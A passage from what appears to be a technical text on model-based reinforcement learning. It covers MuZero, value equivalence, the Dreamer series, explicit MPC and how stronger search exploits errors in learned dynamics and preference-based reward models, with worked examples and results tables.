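MuZero's median score on 57 Atari games was 2,041%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. The previous best program, the model-free R2D2, had reached 1,921% with nearly twice as much data. MuZero beat R2D2 on 42 of the games but sometimes fell far behind, as in Bank Heist, where it scored 1,279 points and R2D2 scored 24,236. With 1% of MuZero's data, the Reanalyze variant reached a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier method using the same amount of data.

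*Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists five successors to MuZero. MuZero Unplugged learns from fixed recordings, and EfficientZero learns from much less play. Sampled MuZero handles large sets of actions, and Stochastic MuZero handles chance events. Gumbel MuZero changes how the search chooses actions and, as He and colleagues note, plays Go strongly with only two or four simulations per move.

Later work has made the search faster and changed the kind of model it uses. MuZero expands its tree one node at a time, which wastes hardware that could process many nodes at once. *TransZero* (2025) replaces the step-by-step dynamics function with a transformer, the network type behind most language models, so it can expand parts of the tree in parallel. *WorldPlanner* (2025) applies tree search to robots but uses a model that predicts images, and each branch of its tree is a short movement that a learned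 policy proposes. MuZero remains the standard example of planning with a latent model, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses it to explain the idea.

### What the hidden state contains

The loss does not require the hidden state to resemble the board or the screen. In the heated room, the hidden state could encode the temperature in any form that $g$ and $f$ can use and leave out the colour of the walls.

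In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined what the hidden states contain. They added a decoder to reconstruct the board or screen from the hidden state, and trained it together with MuZero on 9x9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. The decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength. The score rose from 3,733 to 4,529 in Ms. Pac-Man and fell from 383 to 359 in Breakout.

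In the board games, the decoded stones stayed accurate for a few predicted moves but had blurred by the twentieth. Atari predictions got worse faster, especially for small moving objects. Guei and colleagues also had the model predict whole games from the first position. The decoded boards stayed close to the real games. In Atari, only predictions of five steps stayed close, and the training loss also covers five steps.

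In Breakout, a game about hitting bricks with a ball, the decoder failed to show the ball even for the current screen. The hidden state must still contain some information about the ball, because the policy uses the same state and could hardly score 359 points without tracking it. The decoder was trained to minimise pixel errors, and omitting a few pixels adds little error. However, these hidden states may contain more detail than those of an ordinary MuZero, because Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the other networks.

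### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a precise account of what such a model has to get right. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state, the Bellman update is

$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big],$$

where $\pi$ chooses $a$, and the environment determines $s'$. A model has its own version, $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$, with its own rewards and next states. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ if

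$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v = \mathcal T_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal V.$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as tolerating a wrong model as long as its errors don't affect values.

The choice of functions determines which model errors change the Bellman update. The heated room is equally far from its target at 20 °C and 22 °C, so both have a temperature cost of 1. Let $v$ be the negative of this cost. Heating from 20 °C actually leads to 22 °C with a reward of −3, so the Bellman update is $-3 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -3.9$. A faulty model that predicts the right reward but leaves the room at 20 °C gives the same update.

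But from 22 °C the controller can reach 21 °C by leaving the heater off, while from 20 °C it has to heat. The long-run values of the two-step controller from the previous section are −12.29 at 22 °C and −14.06 at 20 °C. With these values as $v$, the correct update is −14.06, and the faulty model gives −15.65. A model that confuses the two temperatures can therefore match the immediate costs but not the long-run values.

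Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. In a room with ten possible temperatures and two actions, the transition probabilities have 180 free dimensions. Two policies, "always on" and "always off", together with five independent functions leave at most 100. With ten functions, only the true dynamics remain. They also show that when a model class is too simple to capture the full dynamics, maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model within that class. This gives a theoretical reason for the weak link between prediction accuracy and control that Lambert and colleagues found in PETS.

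*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) removes the need to choose the functions. It requires every policy in $\Pi$ to have the same long-run value in the model as in reality, which amounts to matching Bellman updates over ever more steps. Under a smoothness assumption, it proves that minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a measure of how far the model departs from this requirement. But the proof covers only the *behaviour policy*, which produced MuZero's training games.

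That limitation matters for planning because a search has to evaluate actions that the behaviour policy would not take. The two-step controller never leaves the heater off at 20 °C, so a model that is equivalent for this controller alone may predict anything for that action. Suppose it predicts a jump to 21 °C with a reward of 0. Leaving the heater off would then seem to be worth $0.9 \times (-13.65)$, or −12.29, which is higher than the −14.06 for heating. The planner would switch the heater off, and the room would cool to 19 °C.

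### Random environments

So far, each action has led to a single next state. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) examines what MuZero's loss does when outcomes are random. The analysis also matters for TD-MPC2, which uses a version of the same loss.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state A, worth 0, or state B, worth 10. A random model that samples A and B with the correct probabilities will differ from the recorded game half the time, so its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 has an average squared error of 25. Training therefore favors the second model, even though the first describes the environment correctly. In general, the loss includes a penalty equal to the variance of the model's value predictions.

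The value function can suffer too, because MuZero also trains it on predicted states. With the correct random model, half the predictions of A are compared with a recorded game that went to B, and half the predictions of B with one that went to A. The loss then pulls both values towards their average, 5, although planning requires B to have the higher value. The term for $k = 0$ counteracts this, since it compares the value of a real state with what followed that state.

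*λ-models* (2023) concluded that MuZero will not learn the correct value function in random environments. Voelcker and colleagues later found that this bias depends on whether the *model* is random, and that the original MuZero avoids it because its model is deterministic. They proved that, under continuity assumptions, some deterministic model can always predict a next state whose value equals the average value of the real outcomes. The proof covers only a single step and doesn't guarantee that training will find such a model. A plan based on that one predicted state also can't react differently to different outcomes.

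For stochastic models, the loss can be corrected by drawing several predictions and subtracting their estimated variance. On small artificial problems with a fixed policy and known rewards, the corrected loss gave the lowest value errors except where the environment was almost deterministic. Further tests on seven control tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs used an MPC planner instead of tree search. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks and mattered less on the dog tasks. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic, possibly because their errors are harder for a critic to exploit.

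### Accurate near the training data

He et al. measured how quickly MuZero's model becomes unreliable as actions depart from the agent's own behaviour. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, using environments without randomness. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions earned in the environment.

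The model's predictions for the agent's own behaviour were almost perfect a step or two ahead, but the error grew with every further step. He et al. then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error in its predicted return. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate estimates of the value of the better policies that the same agents learned later, so those models could not help a search find those policies.

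Another experiment tested planning directly. It replaced the value network's estimates at the leaves of the search tree with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model and not on the value network. The search ran first with the learned policy as a guide, and then with equal probabilities for all actions.

Without the learned policy, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it partly worked, but far less well than the same search with the true simulator. With the policy as a guide, the search did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. Measurements in Cart Pole suggest that the policy helps by keeping the search among actions whose outcomes the model predicts well. This planning test was harsher than normal play because it left out MuZero's value network. With that network, the full search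 beat the policy alone throughout training in all three games.

### Where search helps

MuZero uses search in several ways, and Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) selectively removed these uses in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. Their eight tasks included Ms. Pac-Man, 9x9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and controlling three simulated bodies. They trained each variant ten times per task and scaled the scores so that random play was 0% and the full MuZero was 100%.

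| Use of the full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, with one step of lookahead for training targets | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Search helps mostly during training, where it provides better targets and more useful games to learn from. Deep search was rarely necessary. Even in Go and Sokoban, a tree two actions deep was enough to train a reasonable policy.

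Search at test time added 7.4 percentage points on the seven tasks other than Go. It made a large difference in Go and Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) but little in most other tasks. Raising the search budget from its normal level to 625 simulations lowered the median score by 4.7 points. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator raised the median by only about 2 points, so model errors can't be the only limit on performance.

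Performance collapsed with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn regardless of what the policy suggests. This happened even with the true simulator, where the value function was the only learned part that the planner relied on. Like the model, the value function was evidently unreliable for positions that the policy seldom reached.

The results in Go seem to contradict this. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a fully trained MuZero up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it played as well as AlphaZero, which had the same time and used the real rules. In Atari, the benefit of longer searches levelled off at around 100 simulations, and much longer searches lowered the score slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari, which is consistent with the images that Guei and colleagues decoded. MuZero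 also trained on Go games generated by 1,000 specialised processors, so fewer positions may have been unfamiliar to it.

Jinke He and colleagues speculate that the learned model mainly helps the network represent values and policies, and contributes less by supporting planning. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network the same size as MuZero's on Ms. Pac-Man with a standard model-free method and no search. It learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower score, but because it lacked both the model's training loss and the search, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Hamrick and colleagues provide clearer evidence about search, since adding it during training nearly doubled the median score.

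A narrow model can still improve play because each search only has to improve a little on the current policy, using actions close to those in the data. The policy then moves towards the search's choices, new games supply data about them, and the region where the model is accurate shifts with the policy. This works as long as the search stays close to the policy and training continues. Hamrick and colleagues also tested finished agents in unfamiliar mazes of a small Pac-Man game, where neither the model nor the policy could adapt. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and beyond that the score fell sharply.

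## Dreamer: planning during training instead of at run time

PlaNet makes 120,000 one-step predictions to choose a single action, then discards them. If the body returns to a similar state a second later, the search starts from scratch. Dreamer has the same kind of world model but uses its predictions to train an actor, which chooses each action in one pass without a search. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version, and three more had appeared by 2025.

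### Learning from imagined rollouts

Dreamer repeats four steps.

1. It trains the world model on recorded images, actions and rewards, much as PlaNet does.
2. It uses the latent states inferred from those recordings as starting points. From each one, the actor chooses an action, the model predicts the next latent state and the reward head predicts the reward. After 15 such steps, the result is what researchers call an imagined rollout.
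3. It trains the critic to predict the returns of these rollouts, and the actor to choose actions that raise them.
4. It runs the actor in the real environment, with some randomness, and adds the new episode to the recordings.

Each update in the first version of Dreamer used 50 sequences of 50 steps, which gave 2,500 starting points. Predicting 15 steps from each made 37,500 predicted steps per update. Dreamer made 100 updates for every new episode of 500 decisions. That comes to 7,500 predictions per real decision, a sixteenth as many as PlaNet made. A million simulator steps took about 3 hours of training, compared with 11 for PlaNet.

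The critic supplies the rewards beyond the rollout, as in TD-MPC2. Dreamer could use the critic's estimate after one step, after all 15, or anywhere in between. A later estimate relies more on predicted rewards and less on the critic. The λ-return averages all of these options:

$$R_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\,\hat c_t\big[(1-\lambda)\,v(z_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}\big], \qquad R_H = v(z_H).$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $\hat c_t$ is the predicted probability that the episode continues, $v$ is the critic, $z$ is the latent state and $H$ is the end of the rollout. The first three versions use $\lambda = 0.95$, which puts 49% of the weight on the full 15-step estimate.

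Suppose a rollout in the heated room starts at 19 °C, rises to 21 °C after one step with the heater on, and falls to 20 °C after one step with it off. The critic's value for 20 °C is correct, but its value for 21 °C is −10 instead of −13.65. With a discount of 0.9, the one-step estimate for 19 °C is $-2 + 0.9 \times (-10)$, or −11. The λ-return is −14.12, much closer to the true value of −14.29, because the one-step estimate, which uses the wrong value, gets only 5% of the weight.

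An error at the end of the rollout has far more influence. DreamerV3's discount is 0.997, so if every step earned the same reward, the critic would supply about 97% of the λ-return. The share is the same in TD-MPC2's three-step plans, even though DreamerV3's rollout is longer.

### The critic loss and the actor loss

In the first two versions, the critic minimises the squared error $\tfrac12\,(v(z_t) - R_t)^2$, with $R_t$ as a fixed target. DreamerV3's critic outputs a probability distribution over possible returns and trains it with cross-entropy. The DreamerV3 actor minimises

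$$-\sum_t \left[\frac{R_t - v(z_t)}{\max(1,S)}\,\log \pi(a_t \mid z_t) + \eta\,\mathrm{H}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid z_t)\big]\right].$$

The difference $R_t - v(z_t)$ is the advantage, the amount by which the rollout's return exceeded the critic's prediction. If it is positive, training makes the chosen action more likely. For example, if the critic predicted −15 from 19 °C and a rollout that began with heating returned −14.1, training raises the probability of heating. This method of learning from sampled actions is called Reinforce. $\mathrm{H}$ is the entropy of the actor's action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and $\eta$ is its weight. $S$ is the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of returns in the training batch, smoothed over time.

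The first Dreamer calculated how a small change in each action would alter the later states, rewards and values, and adjusted the actor accordingly. It could do this because every part of a rollout is a differentiable network. It did not use Reinforce and had no entropy term.

Either way, the actor learns from predicted rewards, and errors in these predictions can mislead it. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, bound the gap between a policy's real and imagined return in a deterministic environment:

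$$|J - \hat J| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\delta.$$

As before, $\epsilon_R$ and $\delta$ are the largest errors in the reward and in the predicted next state. $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how sharply the dynamics, reward and policy respond to changes in their inputs. At a discount of 0.997, a reward error of 0.01 can shift the return by 3.3. The bound requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ to be below 1. Even the heated room fails this condition, because switching on the heater changes the next temperature by 3 °C. In 525 small test problems that met the conditions, the bound always held but was typically 65 times as large as the actual gap.

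Their result on noise is more useful in practice. If the reward errors are random and average zero, they leave the expected Reinforce update unchanged, and more rollouts reduce their effect. More rollouts don't remove a systematic error that favours certain actions, so a reward head that always fails to predict the penalty for 23 °C will keep pushing the actor towards 23 °C.

### From Dreamer to Dreamer 4

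| | Dreamer (2019) | DreamerV2 (2020) | DreamerV3 (2023) | Dreamer 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent state | Continuous | Partly discrete | Partly discrete | Continuous |
| Dynamics network | Recurrent | Recurrent | Recurrent | Transformer |
| Training data | Own episodes | Own episodes | Own episodes | Fixed recordings |
| Actor learns from | Derivatives through the model | Derivatives or Reinforce | Reinforce | Sign of the advantage |
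| Discount | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Extra term in the actor loss | None | Entropy | Entropy | Closeness to recorded play |

On 20 control tasks with image input, the first Dreamer averaged 823 out of 1,000 after five million steps. PlaNet averaged 333 with the same amount of data, and the model-free D4PG averaged 786 with twenty times as much. Part of PlaNet's deficit comes from the setup, because Hafner and colleagues held every action for two simulator steps, whereas the original PlaNet experiments tuned this number for each task. On cartpole swing-up, PlaNet scored 313, compared with 821 in the original experiments.

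The largest gains came on tasks with distant rewards. Dreamer scored 812 on a version of cartpole swing-up with rare rewards, where PlaNet scored less than 1, but the two scored nearly the same on walking. Hafner and colleagues also trained an actor without a critic, which, like PlaNet's search, did not account for rewards beyond its planning horizon. The critic therefore probably explains more of the improvement than the switch from search to an actor.

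In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) introduced DreamerV2, which replaced the Gaussian part of the latent state with several discrete variables, each taking one of a fixed set of values. Trained on one graphics processor, DreamerV2 reached a human-level median score across 55 Atari games. Hafner and colleagues estimated that training MuZero on the same hardware would take over two months. For training the policy, Reinforce worked much better than derivatives through the world model on Atari but much worse on continuous control.

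DreamerV3 aimed to learn very different tasks without retuning. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, tested it on over 150 tasks with a single set of settings, and *Nature* published their work in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. One difficulty was that rewards and observations vary enormously in size. DreamerV3 compresses large inputs with

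$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1),$$

which turns 10,000 into 9.2 and −10,000 into −9.2. For rewards and returns, it uses bins whose positions are evenly spaced on this scale. Return normalisation, the division by $\max(1,S)$, lets the same entropy weight work for tasks with large and small scores. DreamerV3 did better overall than MuZero on 57 Atari games with much less computing, though MuZero still scored twice as high in Ms. Pac-Man.

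In Minecraft, DreamerV3 earned one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, ending with a diamond, plus or minus 0.01 for each heart of health gained or lost. All ten agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, without human examples. None of the three model-free methods they ran for comparison found any. But by the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. Crafting items and breaking blocks were also easier than in the normal game.

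Dreamer 4 drops the fourth step of the loop. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it only on recordings, including 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. They first trained a video model with two billion parameters. Next, they trained an actor to copy the players and a reward head to recognise 20 labelled achievements. Finally, they improved the actor on imagined rollouts.

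In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. The agent followed a fixed list of items to pursue. An actor that started from a pretrained vision-language model and learned to copy the players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Training on imagined rollouts also improved on the policy that Dreamer 4 had learned by copying players, so the larger network was not the only cause of its better results. The diamond rates of DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 aren't comparable, because Dreamer 4 had twice as long per episode but had to craft with a mouse and keyboard.

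Unlike PlaNet and the earlier Dreamers, Dreamer 4 can't collect new episodes to correct its model's predictions of nonexistent rewards. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained its dynamics only on ordinary recordings, since recordings selected for success would have made the predictions too optimistic. They also penalised actions that the players were unlikely to take.

Other successors have changed the network that predicts the latent state. TWISTER uses a transformer, and R2I uses a structured state-space model to carry information over longer periods. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) experiments with both, as well as with DreamerV3. Reward prediction alone was not enough for the first Dreamer, and DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on reconstructing its inputs. R2-Dreamer (2026) nevertheless removes the image decoder, so another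 training signal can evidently replace reconstruction.

### What the actor optimises besides reward

Even with a perfect world model, Dreamer's actor would not simply maximise the designer's total reward. The table lists the additions to that objective and shows whether each could make the actor prefer a policy with a lower total reward.

| Addition | Version | Can it change the ranking of policies? |
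|---|---|---|
| Discount | All | Yes, if rewards arrive at different times |
| Entropy bonus | V2, V3 | Yes, mainly between policies with similar returns |
| Return normalisation | V3 | Only by changing the relative weight of the entropy bonus |
| 1% random actions | V3 | Yes, if one wrong action is costly |
| Sign of the advantage | 4 | Yes, if outcomes are random |
| Closeness to recorded play | 4 | Yes |
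| λ-return | All | No, if the critic is exact |
| Symlog bins | V3, 4 | No, if the critic is exact |

The discount can have the largest effect. With a discount factor of 0.997 per step, two points in 300 steps are worth 0.81 now, so the actor learns to take one point immediately instead. An experienced player needs about 24,000 steps to find a diamond in Minecraft, so at the start of an episode the diamond's one-point reward is worth about $10^{-31}$. DreamerV3 can still learn the task because it also gets rewards for the 11 items that lead to the diamond, and these come sooner.

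DreamerV3 gives the entropy bonus a weight, $\eta$, of only 0.0003. For a single decision, the actor loss is lowest when the probability of each action is proportional to $\exp(R/(S\eta))$, where $R$ is the action's return and $S$ is at least 1. If $S$ is 1,000 and one of two actions returns 0.3 points more, its ideal probability is 73%. With a difference of 3 points, it is above 99.99%. The bonus therefore matters mostly when returns are close, and how close they must be depends on $S$. If more than about 5% of the returns in the training batches are very high, they can make $S$ so large that the actor barely favors actions that earn a small reward the designer cares about. The λ-return does not include the bonus, so the actor has no incentive to seek states where it can act more randomly later.

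When actions are discrete, DreamerV3 also makes the actor choose purely at random 1% of the time. That is about 360 random actions in a full Minecraft episode of 36,000 steps. A route along a cliff may be the fastest for a precise player but worse than a detour for an actor that sometimes steps at random.

Dreamer 4 learns only from whether a rollout's return exceeded the critic's estimate, not by how much. Suppose action A returns 10 with 90% probability and −90 otherwise, while action B returns 10 with 80% probability and −30 otherwise. B is better, with an average return of 2 compared with 0 for A. An exact critic's estimate lies between these averages, so A exceeds it 90% of the time and B only 80%. Training therefore favours A, apart from the pull towards recorded play. This happens only if the outcome becomes known within the rollout, because the critic supplies an average for what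 comes after.

DreamerV3's symlog bins avoid the distortion that MuZero's transformation causes, because DreamerV3 averages the bins in their original units. For an equal chance of 0 or 10,000 points, a perfectly trained network therefore predicts 5,000, whereas it would predict 2,780 with MuZero's transformation.

### Is Dreamer model predictive control?

During training, Dreamer has most parts of an MPC controller: a dynamics model, a learned reward, a 15-step horizon and a terminal value. But an MPC controller plans from the machine's current state and optimises the actions to take from there. Dreamer starts its rollouts from recorded states and optimises the weights of a network that chooses actions in every state.

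At run time, the encoder and recurrent network update the latent state after each observation, and the actor converts it into an action. Dreamer does not predict what would follow from other actions at this stage, so deleting the reward head and the critic after training would not change its behaviour. Like MPC, and like any feedback controller, Dreamer takes one action and then observes again, but it is not MPC in the strict sense because MPC requires an optimisation at every step. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) likewise separates planning at run time from improving a policy with simulated experience.

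Control engineers can also avoid optimising at run time by using explicit MPC, which solves the planning problem in advance for every state in some range and stores the best first action as a function of the state. With a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear constraints, the range divides into regions, each with its own linear formula for the action. At run time, the controller only has to find the region containing the current state and apply its formula.

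In the unstable system from the discussion of terminal costs, the deviation $x$ doubles at every step without control. With the ideal terminal cost, a one-step planner chooses $u = -1.618x$. If the input can't exceed 1 in either direction, the explicit solution has three regions. The controller uses that formula when $x$ is between −0.618 and 0.618, applies −1 above this range, and applies +1 below it. For the heated room, the explicit form of the two-step MPC controller is the thermostat set to 20.5 °C.

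Dreamer, like explicit MPC, does its optimisation beforehand. An explicit MPC rule gives exactly the action that the online optimiser would have found, so any proof of stability or constraint satisfaction for one also holds for the other. Dreamer's actor has no such equivalence to an online optimiser. Its training covers mainly states near the recorded ones and can stop at a poor solution, and the actor loss does not enforce hard limits on the state.

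Dreamer lacks the guarantees of explicit MPC but has a much wider range of uses. The number of regions in explicit MPC grows so quickly that engineers mostly reserve it for small systems, while Dreamer works from images. Dreamer's actor can also react to each predicted state in a rollout, whereas ordinary MPC optimises a fixed sequence of actions, which is a disadvantage when outcomes are random.

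### Checking the actor against a fresh search

Even without a guarantee, one can test whether a search from the same state finds better actions than the trained actor does. *Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests this with SDI, a method built mainly on R2-Dreamer. While collecting training data, SDI runs an MPPI search over 256 sequences of eight actions. Each search takes four rounds, with four random rollouts per sequence, for a total of about 33,000 predictions.

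The winning plan may have scored well partly because of lucky rollouts, so SDI scores both it and the sequence the actor would have chosen again, with four new rollouts each. SDI executes the plan's first action only if the plan's average return exceeds the actor's by more than twice the standard deviation of the actor's returns. Otherwise, the actor chooses the action.

To check these comparisons, Tran and Yu restored the simulator to the same state and executed both choices, for 500 decisions from each of 18 saved agents on five robot-arm tasks. The plan earned a higher real return in 33% of cases. Among the tenth of plans with the largest predicted lead, relative to the spread of the actor's returns, only 42% beat the actor. The remaining cases include ties, so a new search with the same model often failed to improve on the actor but was not necessarily worse.

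The acceptance rule made planning safer over longer periods. Tran and Yu ran each method for 50 steps from 1,800 restored states. Planning with the rule succeeded in 44 attempts where the actor alone would have failed, and failed in 13 where the actor would have succeeded. When the agent followed every plan, those counts were 25 and 31. The rule can't detect an error that all the rollouts share, such as a reward head that consistently overrates a state.

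When SDI follows its planner, it meets every condition of MPC. But it plans only while collecting training data, and Tran and Yu tested the finished actor without the planner. The search can therefore help by improving what the network learns, as in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments with MuZero. On three tasks that require precise handling, the actor succeeded in 53% of attempts, compared with 32% without the acceptance rule and 8% for R2-Dreamer alone.

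SDI also adds a term to the actor's objective that rewards reaching states where different actions have clearly different predicted returns. The robot-arm tasks give no reward before the first success in training, so early on this bonus can be the actor's main training signal. After that success, the bonus fades over 20,000 updates.

Across ten robot-arm tasks, SDI averaged 84%, R2-Dreamer 60%, TD-MPC2 52% and DreamerV3 24%. Tran and Yu produced all these figures in their own runs, and some of their baselines look weak. For example, TD-MPC2 scored 0 on cartpole swing-up, where PlaNet had reached 821 with more data. The comparison between SDI and its own variants is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the older systems.

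## What harder search does to a learned score

The harm from model exploitation depends partly on how hard the planner searches. A planner that compares more plans, or gives more weight to the highest-scoring ones, finds more good plans but also more plans whose scores are too high. The real-world result depends on which kind scores higher.

### Good plans and overrated plans

Suppose each candidate plan's score is its true return plus an independent error, and both are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 10 plans then scores 2.2 points above the mean on average, and the best of 1,000 scores 4.6 points above it. In both cases, half of that margin is error. The overestimate grows, but the chosen plan's true return also rises, from 1.1 to 2.3 points above the mean, so harder search still helps when the errors are of this sort.

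Suppose that one plan in 1,000 leads to states that the training data never covered, and that the network scores such plans at 10 although their true return is −5. The chance of finding at least one of them is 1% among ten random plans and 63% among 1,000. It is almost certain among 10,000, which is as many as PlaNet compares for one decision. Ordinary plans almost never score 10, so the planner picks a bad plan whenever the search finds one. More search therefore raises the chosen plan's score but makes the real outcome worse.

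You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a limit on the damage. Let $D(u)$ be the true cost of plan $u$ and $\hat D(u)$ its predicted cost. If the planner considers the plans in a set $\mathcal U$ and picks $\hat u$, while $u^*$ is really the best, then

$$D(\hat u) - D(u^*) \;\le\; 2 \max_{u \in \mathcal U} |\hat D(u) - D(u)|.$$

If no prediction is off by more than 2, a plan that costs 10 and a plan that costs 6 can both have a predicted cost of 8. The planner may then pick the worse plan, which costs 4 more. Lobel and Parr's bound doubles for the same reason when the policy is optimal in the model.

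The maximum covers every plan the planner considers, so searching more plans can raise it but never lower it. As with Song and Cai's bound, a low average error on recorded data doesn't limit it. Most errors in the set do no harm, though. The proof uses only two of them, how much the model underestimates the cost of the chosen plan and how much it overestimates the cost of the best one.

You et al. also trained world models on two simulated tasks and planned with CEM. Across the runs, prediction error on held-out data had a rank correlation of only 0.024 with success rate, while prediction accuracy on the states the planner reached had a correlation of 0.62. They did only three training runs per setting, and selecting models by their accuracy on those states did no better than selecting them by success rate.

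### A score learned from human preferences

When a reward is hard to write as a formula, a designer can show people pairs of short recordings, ask which is better and train a network on the answers. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the sum of the rewards that the network predicts over a recording. Equal sums give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded answers more probable.

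In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured what happens when MPPI maximises such a score. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Their planner starts from a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each step, it makes 256 noisy versions of the policy's next 20 actions, simulates and scores them, and executes the first action of their weighted average.

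MPPI gives a plan with score $\hat J$ the weight $\exp(\hat J/\lambda)$, so lowering the temperature $\lambda$ makes the search favor high-scoring plans more strongly. At $\lambda = 3$, the gentle setting, one extra point of score multiplies a plan's weight by 1.4. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the hard setting, it multiplies the weight by $e^{100}$, so in practice only the top plan counts.

The planner ran its plans in the true simulator, which rules out errors in the dynamics. As a further control, Bakshi and Bose replaced the learned scorer with the true reward. Any remaining loss must then come from the short horizon or from noise in the proposals.

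The scorers for two simulated bodies, a half-cheetah and a hopper, learned from 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers. Most labels for the robot-arm tasks came from a program that imitates a slightly unreliable person. Bakshi and Bose also labelled some of the arm recordings, without knowing which had the higher return. The table gives the true returns.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | True reward, hard search |
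|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate-slide, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Hard search with a learned scorer did worse than gentle search in every row and worse than using no planner. Hard search with the true reward improved on the cloned policy everywhere except on the hopper. The hopper usually fell after the end of the 20-step plan, and the planner had no terminal value to account for these falls.

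Performance fell most with the scorer trained on the 300 human labels. Its held-out accuracy was 0.97, the best of any scorer in the study, but under hard search the drawer opened in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 10 of 10 for the cloned policy. In a recorded episode, the arm made a pulling movement about 10 cm short of the handle.

In further tests, Bakshi and Bose traced this failure to 55 pairs that the person had marked as too close to call. When they ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well after they removed 55 pairs at random, but never opened the drawer after they removed the 55 close ones. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because it mostly reflects easy comparisons, whereas a planner has to choose among 256 variations of the same plan.

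They also compared the scores with the true returns of the planner's own proposals. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns. The hopper scorer's correlation with the true reward was only 0.08 per step on its labelled data, but it reached 0.66 on the proposals. A designer could not have told from the labelled-data figures which scorer was safer to optimise.

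Harder search also lowered the return when a learned ensemble replaced the true simulator as the dynamics model, from 377 to 255 on the half-cheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer. Planning with the true reward in the same ensemble still beat the cloned policy on both tasks, with returns of 688 and 1,013. A scorer that used camera images ranked held-out pairs about as well as the original, but hard search with it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

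Opening a window was the exception, with hard search raising the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of labels. Random changes to the cloned policy's plan did less harm on this task than on the others, and choosing by score more than made up for that harm. More labels helped on the drawer, where the return with 2,000 synthetic labels rose from 899 under gentle search to 948 under hard search. The same number of labels didn't help on plate-slide, where the return fell from 977 to 319.

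### Error spread times distance moved

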